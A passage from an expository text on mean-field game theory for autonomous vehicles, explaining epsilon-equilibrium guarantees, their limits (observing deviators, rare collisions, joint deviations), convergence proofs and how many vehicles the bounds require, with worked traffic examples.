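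### What the deviating vehicle can see

The definition compares the plan with every strategy that a vehicle may use instead, and the size of epsilon depends on which strategies are allowed. Doncel and colleagues distinguish local strategies, which depend only on the time and the player's own state, from Markov strategies, which also depend on the current distribution of the population. Their theorem covers deviations to local strategies, as does Guo and Laurière's. A player using a local strategy can act on a forecast of the population, but can't react when the population departs from the forecast.

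An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of N cars chooses one of two lanes by tossing a fair coin, and a car's cost is the share of all N cars, itself included, that end up in its lane. This is a simple case of a congestion game that Guo and Laurière use to illustrate their theorem. In the limit of infinitely many cars, each lane holds exactly half of them, so neither lane is better and tossing a coin is a mean-field equilibrium.

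With a finite number of cars, let $K$ be the number of other cars in the left lane. It has a binomial distribution with N−1 trials and probability one half, so a car that chooses left has an expected cost of

$$\frac{1 + (N-1)/2}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2N},$$

which is 0.55 for ten cars. The right lane has the same expected cost. A car that deviates without looking therefore gains nothing, and epsilon is zero.

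Now suppose that one car sees the others' choices before making its own. It takes the emptier lane and pays $(1 + \min(K, N-1-K))/N$. For ten cars, the possibilities are:

| How the other nine split | Probability | Cost in the emptier lane | Saving compared with 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 252/512 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 6 and 3 | 168/512 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 7 and 2 | 72/512 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 8 and 1 | 18/512 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
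| 9 and 0 | 2/512 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

Weighting each saving by its probability gives 63/512, or about 0.123, which is 22 per cent of the car's cost. For any even N, the average saving is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left|K - \frac{N-1}{2}\right| = \frac{N-1}{N\,2^{N-1}}\binom{N-2}{N/2-1}.$$

With 100 cars, the same strategies in the same game have an epsilon of zero if the deviating car cannot observe the others and about 0.040 if it can. The latter is 8 per cent of a cost of 0.505.

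For large N, the saving is close to $0.4/\sqrt N$, which shrinks much more slowly than any one car's influence. With 100 cars, a single car changes another's cost by at most 0.01, but the coin tosses don't cancel out exactly, and the car that looks can exploit the whole imbalance.

Seeing what others do before choosing helps most when there are very few players. In *Large Games*, Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) study a similar game in which people in a pandemic decide whether to go out, which becomes less attractive as more others go out. They point out that with only two players, each would rather wait and see what the other does. In the lane game with two cars, waiting cuts the cost by a third, from 0.75 to 0.50.

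Real vehicles have cameras and radar, so a guarantee that covers only deviators that observe nothing but their own position is too weak. *Mean Field Games: Large Sparse Network Limits and Laplexion Dynamics* (2026) proves a stronger epsilon-equilibrium result, in which the deviator may react to the current state of the entire population. This extra information doesn't help a deviator in the driving game of Huang and colleagues, because nothing in the game is random. Given the starting positions and the others' speed plans, a deviator can calculate where every car will be. Observing the other cars would help if they strayed from their plans, as real cars might.

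### Other equilibria and joint deviations

Strategies can form an epsilon-equilibrium with a small epsilon without being close to an exact equilibrium. *On non-unique solutions in mean field games* (Hajek and Livesay, 2019) studies a game in which each player is in one of two states and incurs a larger penalty when fewer of the others share that state, plus a penalty for switching quickly. If the game lasts long enough and there is little random switching, the mean-field version has at least three solutions when the population starts evenly split. In one the population stays evenly split, and in two others it drifts towards one state or the other. Each solution gives an epsilon-equilibrium whose epsilon goes to zero as the number of players grows. Yet for any finite number of players, there is only one exact equilibrium in strategies that depend on the players' current states.

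Hajek and Livesay conjecture that as the number of players grows, this equilibrium approaches only the stable mean-field solutions. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) describes a case in which the equilibrium does not approach the solutions with the lowest cost.

The finite game can also have exact equilibria that the mean-field game lacks. In an example by Doncel and colleagues, players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the only mean-field equilibrium, everyone defects, and each player's cost is 2 per unit of time. With finitely many players, another equilibrium has everyone cooperate until someone defects, after which everyone defects. The threat of retaliation deters defection, so each player's cost is only 1. This threat can't work in the mean-field game because one defector does not change the distribution and so goes unnoticed. *A "trembling hand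 perfect" equilibrium* (2025) gives another example, where some equilibria of the N-player game converge to neither of the two mean-field equilibria.

The definition also covers only deviations by a single vehicle, so it doesn't limit what several vehicles could gain by deviating together. For example, the two motorway cars would both gain by moving together from the Nash equilibrium to 26 and 24. In the lane game with ten cars, two cars that agree to take different lanes each lower their expected cost from 0.55 to 0.50 without seeing the other cars' choices, although neither could gain by deviating alone without seeing them. If one company's software drives many of the cars on a road, a single update would change all their strategies together.

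### Rare collisions

Epsilon usually refers to an expected cost, an average over everything that might happen. An event that is rare enough barely changes the average, however serious it is. Suppose an ordinary trip costs 100 and a collision adds 10,000. A designer compares the recommended plan with two more careful ones that avoid collisions but take slightly longer:

| Plan | Cost of a trip without a collision | Collisions per 10,000 trips | Average cost |
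|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Careful, short delay | 100.5 | 0 | 100.5 |
| Careful, longer delay | 101.5 | 0 | 101.5 |

If the plan with the short delay is the best response, switching to it lowers the cost by 0.5. The recommended plan then meets the guarantee with an epsilon of 0.5, about half a per cent of its cost, while causing 100 collisions per million trips. If the only careful plan is the one with the longer delay, the recommended plan is the best response, and the collisions occur in an exact equilibrium.

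A larger penalty would make epsilon reflect the collisions. If a collision added 1,000,000 to the cost, the recommended plan's average cost would be 200, and switching to the short delay would reduce it by 99.5. The two cost functions of Huang and colleagues ignore the distance to the car in front, so a collision adds nothing to the cost and cannot affect epsilon. A plan's safety therefore needs a separate check, such as the smallest gap between any two cars.

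### Guarantees with exceptions

Some theorems use weaker definitions, which allow gains above epsilon for certain vehicles or in certain events. In *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider players who interact more with some players than with others. In their $(\varepsilon, p)$-equilibrium, at least a share $1-p$ of the players can gain no more than epsilon, and the remainder can gain any amount. With 100 vehicles and $p$ equal to 0.05, up to five vehicles have no guarantee, and they could all be at the same junction.

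Djete and Touzi observe that nearly all existing results bound a player's gain only on average, which can hide a large gain for a vehicle that starts in an unusual state. If one starting state in 1,000 allowed a gain of 100 and the others allowed none, the average gain would be 0.1. Their $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-equilibrium instead limits the gain to epsilon for every player whose starting state lies within a distance $n^\delta$ of a central point, where $n$ is the number of players. The limit does not apply to players who start further out. With $\delta$ equal to one half, the distance is 10 for 100 players and 100 for 10,000, so the guarantee covers more extreme starting states as the number of players grows.

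They prove that mean-field strategies satisfy this definition when $n$ is large enough, for $\delta$ below a limit that depends on how the population affects each player. For vehicles, the exempt states might be positions far behind the rest of the traffic or exceptionally high speeds. On a ring road of fixed length with a speed limit, positions and speeds are bounded, so the exemption applies to no vehicle once $n$ is large enough.

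The guarantee in Kalai (2001), *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, covers every player but can fail in rare outcomes. A set of strategies is $(\varepsilon, \rho)$ ex-post Nash if, with probability at least $1-\rho$, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing their action after seeing what everyone did. In the lane game, the probability that some car could save more than 0.2 in this way is 34 per cent with ten cars, 3.5 per cent with 100, and less than one in a billion with 1,000. Kalai proves that $\rho$ falls exponentially with the number of players for a broad class of games in which players choose once, at the same time. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) extends the argument to games in which players move in sequence, learn part of what others have done or revise their choices, as drivers do.

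These results require that a small change in the proportions of players making each choice has only a small effect on anyone's payoff. In Kalai's example of what can happen otherwise, people choose between two kinds of computer, and all but one of them want to match the choice of the remaining player, an expert. If they each choose at random, about half will regret their choice once they see the expert's, however many players there are. A driver following another car is in a similar position, because the driver's cost depends heavily on what one particular vehicle does.

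## Why the promise holds when there are many vehicles

The mean-field guarantee requires that no single vehicle affect any other much and that the random differences between many vehicles largely cancel out. The proof is short if each vehicle's motion depends only on its own choices, as in the highway game of Huang and colleagues, where a car moves at whatever speed it selects. Guo and Laurière give a version for games with a finite number of states, actions and time steps.

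### The simplest case

Suppose N cars drive on a ring road divided into cells, and each car chooses a speed at every time step. A car's state is the cell it is in. Its next cell depends on its speed and perhaps on chance, but not on the other cars. Its cost depends on its own cell and speed, and on the share of cars in each cell at each speed. All the cars have the same cost function, and their starting cells are independent draws from one distribution.

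Let $\hat\pi$ be a mean-field equilibrium strategy, and let $m$ be the mean field that results when every vehicle uses it. Suppose one vehicle deviates to a local strategy $\pi$, which depends only on the time and the vehicle's own state. Its cost is $J(\pi; m)$ in the limit game, and its expected cost is $J^N(\pi, \hat\pi)$ in the $N$-vehicle game when the other $N-1$ vehicles use $\hat\pi$.

The other N−1 cars move independently, because no car's actions affect how another moves. They also follow the same strategy and start from the same distribution, so at any time $t$ their cells and speeds are N−1 independent draws from $m_t$. By the law of large numbers, their actual distribution, $\bar m^{N-1}_t$, gets close to $m_t$ as N grows, just as the share of heads in many coin tosses gets close to one half.

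Adding the deviating car changes each share by at most 1/N, whatever that car does. The distribution of all N cars, $m^N_t$, therefore satisfies

$$\|m^N_t - m_t\| \le \frac{1}{N} + \|\bar m^{N-1}_t - m_t\|,$$

where the double bars stand for the largest error in any share. The right-hand side does not contain $\pi$, so one value of N is large enough for every deviation at once. Without this, a car might always find some further strategy for which N was still too small.

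Costs are continuous in the distribution, meaning that a small enough error in the shares causes only a small error in the cost. The deviating car's own movement causes no error, because it moves in the same way in both games. For any small number $\eta$, then, there is a number of cars beyond which $J^N(\pi,\hat\pi)$ and $J(\pi;m)$ differ by at most $\eta$ for every strategy $\pi$, including $\hat\pi$ itself. This gives

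$$J^N(\pi,\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi;m) - \eta \;\ge\; J(\hat\pi;m) - \eta \;\ge\; J^N(\hat\pi,\hat\pi) - 2\eta.$$

The outer inequalities move from the finite game to the limit game and back, and each adds $\eta$ to the bound. The middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ is a best response to $m$. A car therefore saves at most $2\eta$ by deviating. This $2\eta$ is the epsilon of the guarantee, and it applies to every car because they are all alike.

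| Step | Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The other cars are independent draws | Independence | Sudden rain slows every car at once |
| All the draws come from $m$ | Symmetry | Some of the vehicles are trucks |
| One deviator changes each share by at most 1/N | Influence of order 1/N | Other cars react to the deviator |
| A small error in the shares means a small error in cost | Continuity | A penalty begins abruptly at a threshold |

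### When vehicles affect one another's motion

Congestion usually affects how vehicles move as well as their costs. Guo and Laurière describe a routing game in which a driver's state is the current road link and the time left before the driver can leave that link. The wait is longer when more drivers are on the link. The simple proof does not cover this game, because drivers who delay one another are not independent. The deviator's journey also differs slightly between the finite game and the limit game.

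A deviator's influence can now spread. By entering a link, one driver delays others, who reach the next link later and change the traffic there. The proof therefore needs a limit on how quickly small disturbances grow. Suppose a disturbance can grow by at most 10 per cent per time step. The deviator's initial effect of 1/N is then at most 6.7/N after 20 steps and 117/N after 50. Both bounds go to zero as N grows, but the longer horizon may require many more cars to make the effect equally small.

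Doncel and colleagues get such a limit by assuming that the rates at which players change state are Lipschitz continuous in the population distribution, so a change in the distribution alters the rates by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Without this assumption, the equation for the population may have several solutions or none, and the mean field is not well defined. Costs need only be continuous. The guarantee then holds over a finite horizon, and over an infinite one if players discount future costs, which reduces the weight of late errors.

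Errors in the distant future matter more if each player minimises a long-run average. Saldi (2019), in *Discrete-time average-cost mean-field games on Polish spaces*, proves the guarantee for this case and allows states such as position and speed to vary continuously. He again assumes that the population does not affect a player's motion, and adds a condition that makes the effect of a player's starting state fade over time. Some fixed part of the probability distribution for a player's next state must be the same for every current state and action. Cars do not meet this condition if the time step is short, since two cars a kilometre apart cannot reach the same place within a second.

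### How fast epsilon shrinks

Continuity alone gives no rate, because a continuous cost can still be extremely sensitive to the distribution. If the cost changes at most in proportion to the error in the shares, the rate follows from the two terms in the inequality above. One is the deviator's influence, 1/N. The other is sampling fluctuation, which is larger. When each car has a probability $p$ of being in a given group, the standard error of the group's share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or $0.5/\sqrt N$ if $p$ is one half:

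| Cars | Influence of one car | Standard error of a share near one half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Epsilon is then at most of order $1/\sqrt N$. In the bachelor's thesis *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous—Time Finite State Space Games*, Grassi (2026) simulated how closely a finite population follows its mean field and found the same rate.

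This bound can be loose. In the lane game, a car's cost is the share of cars in its lane. With 100 cars, the bound is about 0.10, but a car that can't see the others' choices gains nothing by deviating. Shares above and below the mean-field value cancel out in the average cost, and the proof doesn't account for this.

How well they cancel depends on the shape of the cost. Suppose that N cars each choose between a main road, which always costs zero, and a shortcut, whose cost depends on the share $M$ of cars that take it. In each version below, the shortcut also costs zero when exactly half take it, so tossing a coin is a mean-field equilibrium. With a finite number of cars the shortcut costs a little more than zero on average, and a car can save by always taking the main road. Epsilon is the amount it saves:

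| Cost of the shortcut | 10 cars | 100 cars | 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M-\tfrac12$ | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| $(M-\tfrac12)^2$ | 0.0125 | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| $M-\tfrac12$ if more than half take it, otherwise 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.0010 |
| 1 if more than half take it, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the linear cost, the fluctuations cancel, leaving only the effect of the car's own presence on the shortcut, so epsilon is $1/(4N)$. With the squared cost, they don't cancel, but they affect the average cost through their variance, which is of order 1/N. The same holds for any cost with a bounded second derivative, by Taylor's theorem, so epsilon shrinks at a rate of 1/N for smooth costs in this simple setting.

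The third cost resembles a queue, with delays only when more than half of the cars take the shortcut. Days with fewer cars on the shortcut don't offset those delays, so epsilon shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. Having a hundred times as many cars reduces epsilon by a factor of about 11.

The last cost violates the continuity assumption. No matter how many cars there are, a car that takes the shortcut has an even chance of finding it too full, so epsilon never shrinks.

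A game with a discontinuous cost can have no mean-field equilibrium. In an example by Doncel and colleagues, players can take an action that gradually moves them from one state to another. The action earns a reward until more than half of the population has moved, and a penalty after that. If everyone stops when half have moved, the share stays at one half and the action would still earn the reward, so each player would rather have continued. If everyone continues, the share passes one half and the action is penalized, so each player would rather have stopped.

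### Individual differences and faraway errors

Players who differ from one another bring in another source of fluctuation. Abi Jaber, Neuman and Voß (2026), in *Equilibrium in Functional Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interaction*, study linear-quadratic games, in which payoffs are quadratic in a player's own action and the average action. Each player also has an individual input, which for a car might be its preferred speed. If $h(N)$ bounds the mean-square difference between the average input of N players and its limit, epsilon is of order

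$$\max\left(\sqrt{h(N)},\; \frac1N\right).$$

If the inputs are independent, $h(N)$ is of order $1/N$ and epsilon is of order $1/\sqrt N$. For example, if preferred speeds vary with a standard deviation of 3 metres per second, the average over 100 cars has a standard error of 0.3 metres per second. If the inputs average out exactly, $h(N)$ is zero and epsilon improves to order $1/N$.

The deviator in this result may use information about everyone's inputs, so it can know more than a car that knows only its own state. The bound grows with the square of the deviation's size, so a single epsilon covers only deviations of limited size. For cars, a speed limit would cap the size of a deviation.

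Proofs for general continuous models can give slower rates, because they may use a stricter measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose half of the cars should be in one platoon and half in another a kilometre ahead, but each car joins one of them at random. With 100 cars, the share in each platoon is off by about 4 percentage points on average. Correcting the split means moving 4 per cent of the cars by one kilometre, an average of 40 metres across all 100. The root-mean-square distance, which gives long moves more weight, is 200 metres.

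With 10,000 cars, the share is typically off by 0.004. The average distance falls to 4 metres, but the root-mean-square distance falls only to 63 metres. The average shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ and the root-mean-square as $N^{-1/4}$, so a proof that bounds the cost error by the root-mean-square distance gives an epsilon of order $N^{-1/4}$. Halving that bound takes sixteen times as many cars, compared with four times for a bound of order $1/\sqrt N$ and twice for one of order $1/N$.

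Describing each vehicle in more detail can also slow the rate. A grid of 10,000 points has 100 along each axis if it covers position and speed, but only ten if it also covers lateral position and heading, so a cost that depends on the fine detail of the distribution becomes hard to approximate. The rate can still be $1/\sqrt N$ or better if the cost depends on only a few averages.

### From the finite game to the limit

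The argument so far shows that a mean-field equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium of the finite game. It does not follow that equilibria of the finite game approach a mean-field equilibrium as N grows. Guo and Laurière focus on the first result because it does not require the finite game to have an exact equilibrium, and because it justifies solving the mean-field game in practice. That result is enough for an engineer who will program the cars, but someone who wants to predict how independently designed cars will behave also needs the convergence result.

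The converse holds for local strategies. Doncel and colleagues consider a sequence of games with more and more players and, for each game, an epsilon-equilibrium in local strategies, with epsilon going to zero along the sequence. They prove that some subsequence of these strategies converges to a mean-field equilibrium. If there are several mean-field equilibria, different subsequences may converge to different ones.

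It can fail when players respond to the current state of the population. In the earlier example, where a single defection makes everyone defect, the others switch at random times, so the share of defectors after a time $t$ is about $1-e^{-t}$. If players discount future costs at a rate $\beta$, a defector's total cost is at least about $2/(\beta(\beta+1))$, while cooperating costs $1/\beta$. The threat of mass defection therefore deters players from defecting if $\beta$ is below one. With $\beta$ equal to 0.5, defecting costs at least 2.67 and cooperating costs 2. The mean-field equilibrium, in which everyone defects, costs 4, and adding players does not close the gap between this and the cost of cooperating.

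In this example, a fixed end to the game removes the threat, because nobody can punish a defection at the last moment. Players reason backward from there and defect throughout. But Doncel and colleagues also construct a finite-horizon game with a third action, a punishment. Players cooperate at first and defect later, and they all switch to the punishment if anyone breaks this pattern. The threat remains credible to the end because everyone choosing the punishment is itself an equilibrium. Each player's cost is lower than in either mean-field equilibrium, however many players there are.

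Repeated games can have many such equilibria. In one, players defect for $k$ rounds and then cooperate as long as everyone follows this pattern. Costs in this game are negative, so they represent rewards. If each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, the cost per player is $-1-\delta^k$, or −1.59 with $\delta = 0.9$ and $k = 5$. In the mean-field game, one player can defect in every round without affecting the others and get a cost of −2.18, so the pattern is not an equilibrium there.

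The 1/N assumption fails for these strategies because one defection, though it changes the share of cooperators by only 1/N, changes what everybody does next. On a road, the equivalent would be cars that let others merge only as long as every car does so. Doncel and colleagues believe that finite-game equilibria would approach mean-field ones in many games where players have incomplete information, but they leave the question open. The counterexamples do not contradict the epsilon guarantee, since the mean-field strategies remain nearly optimal against one another.

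Retaliation is also impossible if players can't react to a deviation. In the linear-quadratic games of Abi Jaber and colleagues, actions depend on outside inputs and not on what other players do. The finite game's equilibrium approaches the mean-field one, with a mean-square difference of order $\max(1/N^2, h(N))$. In Huang and colleagues' model, cars commit to speed profiles in advance. This also rules out retaliation, but it doesn't by itself prove that the equilibria converge.

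### The two driving costs

Huang and colleagues test their speed plans by simulation, but much of the proof carries over to their game. The cars are alike, and each car's motion depends only on its own speed. The motion is also deterministic, which may even help. If 100 cars start at positions that divide the initial density into equal parts, the share of cars on any stretch of road is off by at most 0.01, compared with a standard error of up to 0.05 for random positions. The density moves with the cars as they follow the speed field, so the shares stay this accurate as long as nobody deviates.

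A car's cost depends on the smoothed density, however, and not directly on these shares. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the smoothed density and the mean field, as a fraction of the jam density, at any place and time and for any deviation by one car. Replacing one density by the other changes the separable running cost by at most $d$. In the non-separable cost, the density appears multiplied by $u/u_{\max}$, which is at most one, so $d$ is again an upper bound. Over a horizon $T$, the total cost changes by at most $dT$. The chain of inequalities from the simplest case then gives

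$$\varepsilon \le 2dT$$

for both costs. If $d$ is 0.02, epsilon is at most 0.04 per unit of time. In the earlier example of steady traffic at 60 cars per kilometre, with the non-separable cost, that is 22 per cent of the difference between following the plan and standing still.

For $d$ to go to zero, the smoothing window must be narrow but contain many cars, as explained earlier. One car's influence on the density is of order one over the number of cars in the window, and that number may be far smaller than $N$.

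The argument also requires a mean-field equilibrium, which the separable game is known to have. For non-separable costs in general, the existence and uniqueness results that Huang and colleagues cite apply only when the planning horizon is short or the initial density is low.

Some non-separable costs are easier, such as the earlier cost $\tfrac12(U(\rho)-u)^2$, which is based on the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards speed $U(\rho)$. If every car drives at $U$ of the smoothed density around it, and these speeds are within the limits, all costs are zero, so this is an exact Nash equilibrium for any number of cars.

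Dividing the road into cells also makes it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. Guo and Laurière show that a finite-state game has a mean-field equilibrium whenever its costs and motion are continuous in the distribution. This covers the non-separable driving cost on a road with finitely many cells, speeds and time steps, over any finite horizon. Their other theorem shows that the resulting strategy is an epsilon-equilibrium against local deviations when N is large enough. The strategy may choose speeds at random, and there may be more than one equilibrium. Neither theorem shows that these equilibria approach a smooth solution of the original equations as the cells get smaller.

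The number of cells also has to stay fixed while the number of cars grows. On the 120-cell grid that Huang and colleagues use, 1,200 cars average only ten per cell. If each car's position is drawn independently and uniformly along the road, the number in a cell has a standard deviation of about three, so the density a car encounters typically differs from the average by nearly a third.

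## How many vehicles the guarantee needs

Guo and Laurière prove that some number of vehicles is always enough, but finding that number requires the constant in front of $1/\sqrt N$. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) work out the constant for games with finitely many states, actions and time steps. A road divided into cells fits this description, and their result also covers games in which traffic affects how a vehicle moves.

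### The bound and its constants

Yardim and colleagues scale the game so that each time step costs a vehicle between 0 and 1. (Their paper uses rewards, which makes no difference here.) Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the total cost is then between 0 and $H$. If $N$ vehicles use the mean-field strategy and one of them considers switching to another local strategy, the most it can save is

$$\varepsilon \le 2\delta + \frac{C_1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{C_2}{N}.$$

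The first term does not depend on the number of vehicles. A numerical solver usually stops a little short of the exact mean-field equilibrium, and $\delta$ is the amount a vehicle could still save in the mean-field game itself. In *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021) solved a game for 14,000 vehicles on the Sioux Falls road network, a standard test case with 76 links. When their solver stopped, a driver could still save 1.55 on a trip of about 27.5. A $\delta$ of that size adds 3.1 to the bound, or 11 per cent of the trip.

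The second term comes from random fluctuations in where the other vehicles are, and the third from the deviating vehicle's own influence on the traffic. Their constants are

$$C_1 = |S|\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\left[\left(2L_\mu + \frac{L_s}{2}\right)A_H + K_\mu B_H\right], \qquad C_2 = K_a\left[L_\mu A_{H-1} + K_\mu B_{H-1}\right].$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\lvert S\rvert$ | Number of states, such as cells of the road |
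| $L_\mu$ | Largest change in one step's cost per unit of change in the traffic distribution |
| $L_s$ | Largest difference in one step's cost between two states, with the same action and traffic |
| $K_\mu$ | Largest change in a vehicle's next-state probabilities per unit of change in the traffic distribution |
| $K_a$ | Largest difference in those probabilities between two actions, at most 2 |
| $L$ | Largest factor by which a difference between two traffic distributions can grow in one step |

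The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each cell, so moving 1 per cent of the cars from one cell to another changes the distribution by 0.02.

$A_H$ and $B_H$ describe how errors build up over time. At each step, chance shifts the share of vehicles in a cell by at most $\sqrt{\pi/(2N)}$ on average, and summing over all cells gives the factor $|S|\sqrt{\pi/2}$. The next step multiplies the existing error by up to $L$ and adds a new one, so after $k$ steps the bound on the total error is proportional to $1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}$. Each step contributes to the cost, so $A_H$ sums these terms for $k = 1$ to $H$. If traffic affects motion, an error also changes where the deviating vehicle goes, and so its costs at all later steps. $B_H$ accounts for this by summing $A_1$ to $A_{H-1}$.

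### Short and long horizons

If $L$ is below one, old errors fade, and $A_H$ grows in proportion to $H$. If $L$ is exactly one, they persist, and $A_H$ is $H(H+1)/2$. (The paper's shorthand for this case gives $k-1$ for a sum of $k$ ones, but the sum is $k$.) If $L$ is above one, each error keeps growing, and $A_H$ grows exponentially:

| Horizon $H$ | $A_H$ with $L = 0.5$ | $A_H$ with $L = 1$ | $A_H$ with $L = 1.5$ |
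|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 18 | 55 | 320 |
| 20 steps | 38 | 210 | 19,906 |
| 40 steps | 78 | 820 | 66 million |

The number of vehicles needed grows with the square of $C_1$. With $L = 1.5$, the $A_H$ term alone multiplies the number needed for the same percentage accuracy by nearly 1,000 when the horizon extends from 10 to 20 steps. The $B_H$ term makes the dependence on the horizon steeper. With both terms included, Yardim and colleagues summarise the growth of the constants as $H^2/(1-L)$ for $L < 1$, $H^3$ for $L = 1$, and $H^2(L^{H+1}-1)/(L-1)$ for $L > 1$.

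$L$ is unlikely to be below one for vehicles. Cars in two distant cells cannot reach the same cell in one step, so a distribution with all the traffic in one of those cells and a distribution with all of it in the other are as far apart after the step as before. $L$ is one if traffic does not affect motion, and can be as large as $1 + K_\mu$ if it does.

Some authors assume conditions that rule out exponential growth. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) has an exploitability bound that grows as $H^2$, but its proof assumes a limit on the exponential factor. Yang, whose method lets agents act at different times, proves a $1/\sqrt N$ bound, but it applies only when the population's effect on each agent's movement is weak enough.

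### A road with 20 cells and 10 time steps

Suppose that a ring road has 20 cells, and that a car's cost at each of 10 steps is the share of all cars that are in its cell. Moving 1 per cent of the cars into that cell changes the distribution by 0.02 and the cost by 0.01, so $L_\mu$ is one half. $L_s$ is one, because one cell could contain every car and another none. $K_a$ is 2, because different speeds lead to different cells. Suppose also that cars move at whatever speed they choose, as in the highway game of Huang and colleagues, so that $K_\mu$ is zero and $L$ is one. With an exact solver, $\delta$ is zero as well. Then

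$$C_1 = 20 \times 1.2533 \times 1.5 \times 55 \approx 2{,}068, \qquad C_2 = 2 \times 0.5 \times 45 = 45.$$

With 100 cars the bound is 207, but no car's total cost can exceed 10, so the bound is vacuous because any strategy satisfies it. The bound first falls below 10 at about 42,800 cars. Lowering it to 0.5, which is 5 per cent of the range, takes about 17 million, because reducing the $1/\sqrt N$ term by a factor of 20 takes 400 times as many cars.

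Even 0.5 is a large epsilon on this road. In evenly spread traffic, each cell contains 5 per cent of the cars, so a car's cost is about 0.05 per step, or 0.5 over the trip. The guarantee would therefore allow a car to save as much as the entire cost of its trip by changing strategy.

A more realistic cost would reach its maximum when the cell is full. If a cell is full when it contains 10 per cent of the cars, the cost rises ten times as fast and $L_\mu$ is 5. We could instead keep the original cost and let traffic delay cars. Suppose a car's attempt to move forward fails with a probability equal to half the share of cars in the next cell. In evenly spread traffic, one attempt in 40 would fail. Under this rule, $K_\mu$ is 0.5 and $L$ is at most 1.5.

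| Version of the road | Cars for a bound below 10 | Cars for a bound below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost is the share of cars in the cell | 43,000 | 17 million |
| Cost peaks when a cell contains 10 per cent of the cars | 2.1 million | 840 million |
| Cost is the share, and traffic can hold a car up | 3.5 million | 1.4 billion |

These numbers are sensitive to the estimates of the constants. Yardim and colleagues give a general formula for an upper limit on $L$. For the first road, the formula gives 2, while the true value is 1. Using 2 would raise the first entry in the table from 43,000 to 59 million.

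The number of cars needed also grows with the square of the number of grid cells, and roughly with the square of the number of time steps. For the first version of the road, on the grid that Huang and colleagues use, with 120 cells and 480 time steps, a bound of 5 per cent of the range would require about 1.2 trillion cars. A finer grid does not make real traffic less predictable, so much of this number must come from the way the proof adds up errors.

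### Two to 25 agents

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls the mean-field guarantee vacuous for most benchmarks in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which have between 2 and 25 agents. Garrido-Merchán argues only from the rate, $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.316 for ten agents, 0.1 for 100 and 0.032 for 1,000. Garrido-Merchán does not object to using mean-field methods with few agents, as long as people describe them as heuristics.

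These figures leave out the constant, which can change the conclusion in either direction. If the constant equalled the range of possible payoffs, the bound for 25 agents would be 20 per cent of that range, which is loose but not vacuous. The bound for 25 agents is vacuous only if the constant is at least five times the range. On the first version of the road the constant is 207 times the range, so the conclusion that the bound is vacuous for small numbers easily holds there. But Garrido-Merchán also describes the bound as informative for traffic systems and other applications with 1,000 or more agents. With 1,000 cars, the bound for this road is still more than six times the largest possible cost.

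### A game in which the mean field fails

A better proof could lower these numbers for some games but not all. Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which the mean-field strategy performs badly unless the number of agents grows exponentially with the horizon.

Each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability, and the game then runs in rounds of two steps. In the first step, the agents choose between two actions, A and B. In the second, they collect a reward and move to a new side at random. Their actions don't affect which side they move to. The game needs six states, two for the sides and four to record which side an agent was on and what it chose.

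Each agent's probability of going left next depends on the share of agents already there, and is eight times as far from 50 per cent as that share is, until it reaches 0 or 100 per cent. If 51 per cent are on the left, each agent goes left next with a probability of 58 per cent. If more than 56.25 per cent are on the left, they all go left and stay together from then on.

The reward for action A is the share of agents on the agent's own side, divided by the share on the more crowded side. The reward for action B is the share on the opposite side, divided by the same number. The less popular action also gets a small bonus. In the mean-field game the two sides remain exactly equal, so A and B give the same reward apart from the bonus, and the only equilibrium is to choose between them with equal probability.

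With 10,000 agents, the first split typically differs from an even one by about half a percentage point. Ignoring further randomness, the larger side then grows from 50.5 per cent to 54, 82 and 100 per cent in successive rounds. Once everyone is on one side, choosing A gives a reward of 1 and choosing B gives none, but the mean-field strategy still chooses B half of the time. An agent can therefore gain about 1.25 over ten steps by always choosing A, where the maximum total reward, excluding bonuses, is 5. With a million agents, a hundred times as many, the same thing happens one round later, so the approximation stays accurate for only about two more time steps.

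The theorem states that either $N$ is at least of order $2^H$ or the exploitability is at least of order $H$. The explicit inequality behind it is weak for short horizons. Apart from small corrections, it puts the gain at no less than

$$\frac H4 - 24 - \frac59\log_5 N,$$

which is positive for 100 agents only when there are more than 102 steps. The rough calculation above suggests that the trouble starts much earlier.

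The agents' movement and rewards in this game are Lipschitz continuous, with constants of 8 and 2. Lipschitz continuity alone therefore can't guarantee a good approximation over a long horizon with a reasonable number of agents. An additional assumption can provide that guarantee. For example, if the population does not affect how agents move, differences between distributions cannot grow. The finite game isn't especially difficult. Yardim and colleagues remark that over a long horizon, a simple strategy that stays the same at every step has a small exploitability per step. The mean-field analysis doesn't reveal this strategy because the imbalance that makes it profitable never occurs in the limit of infinitely many agents.

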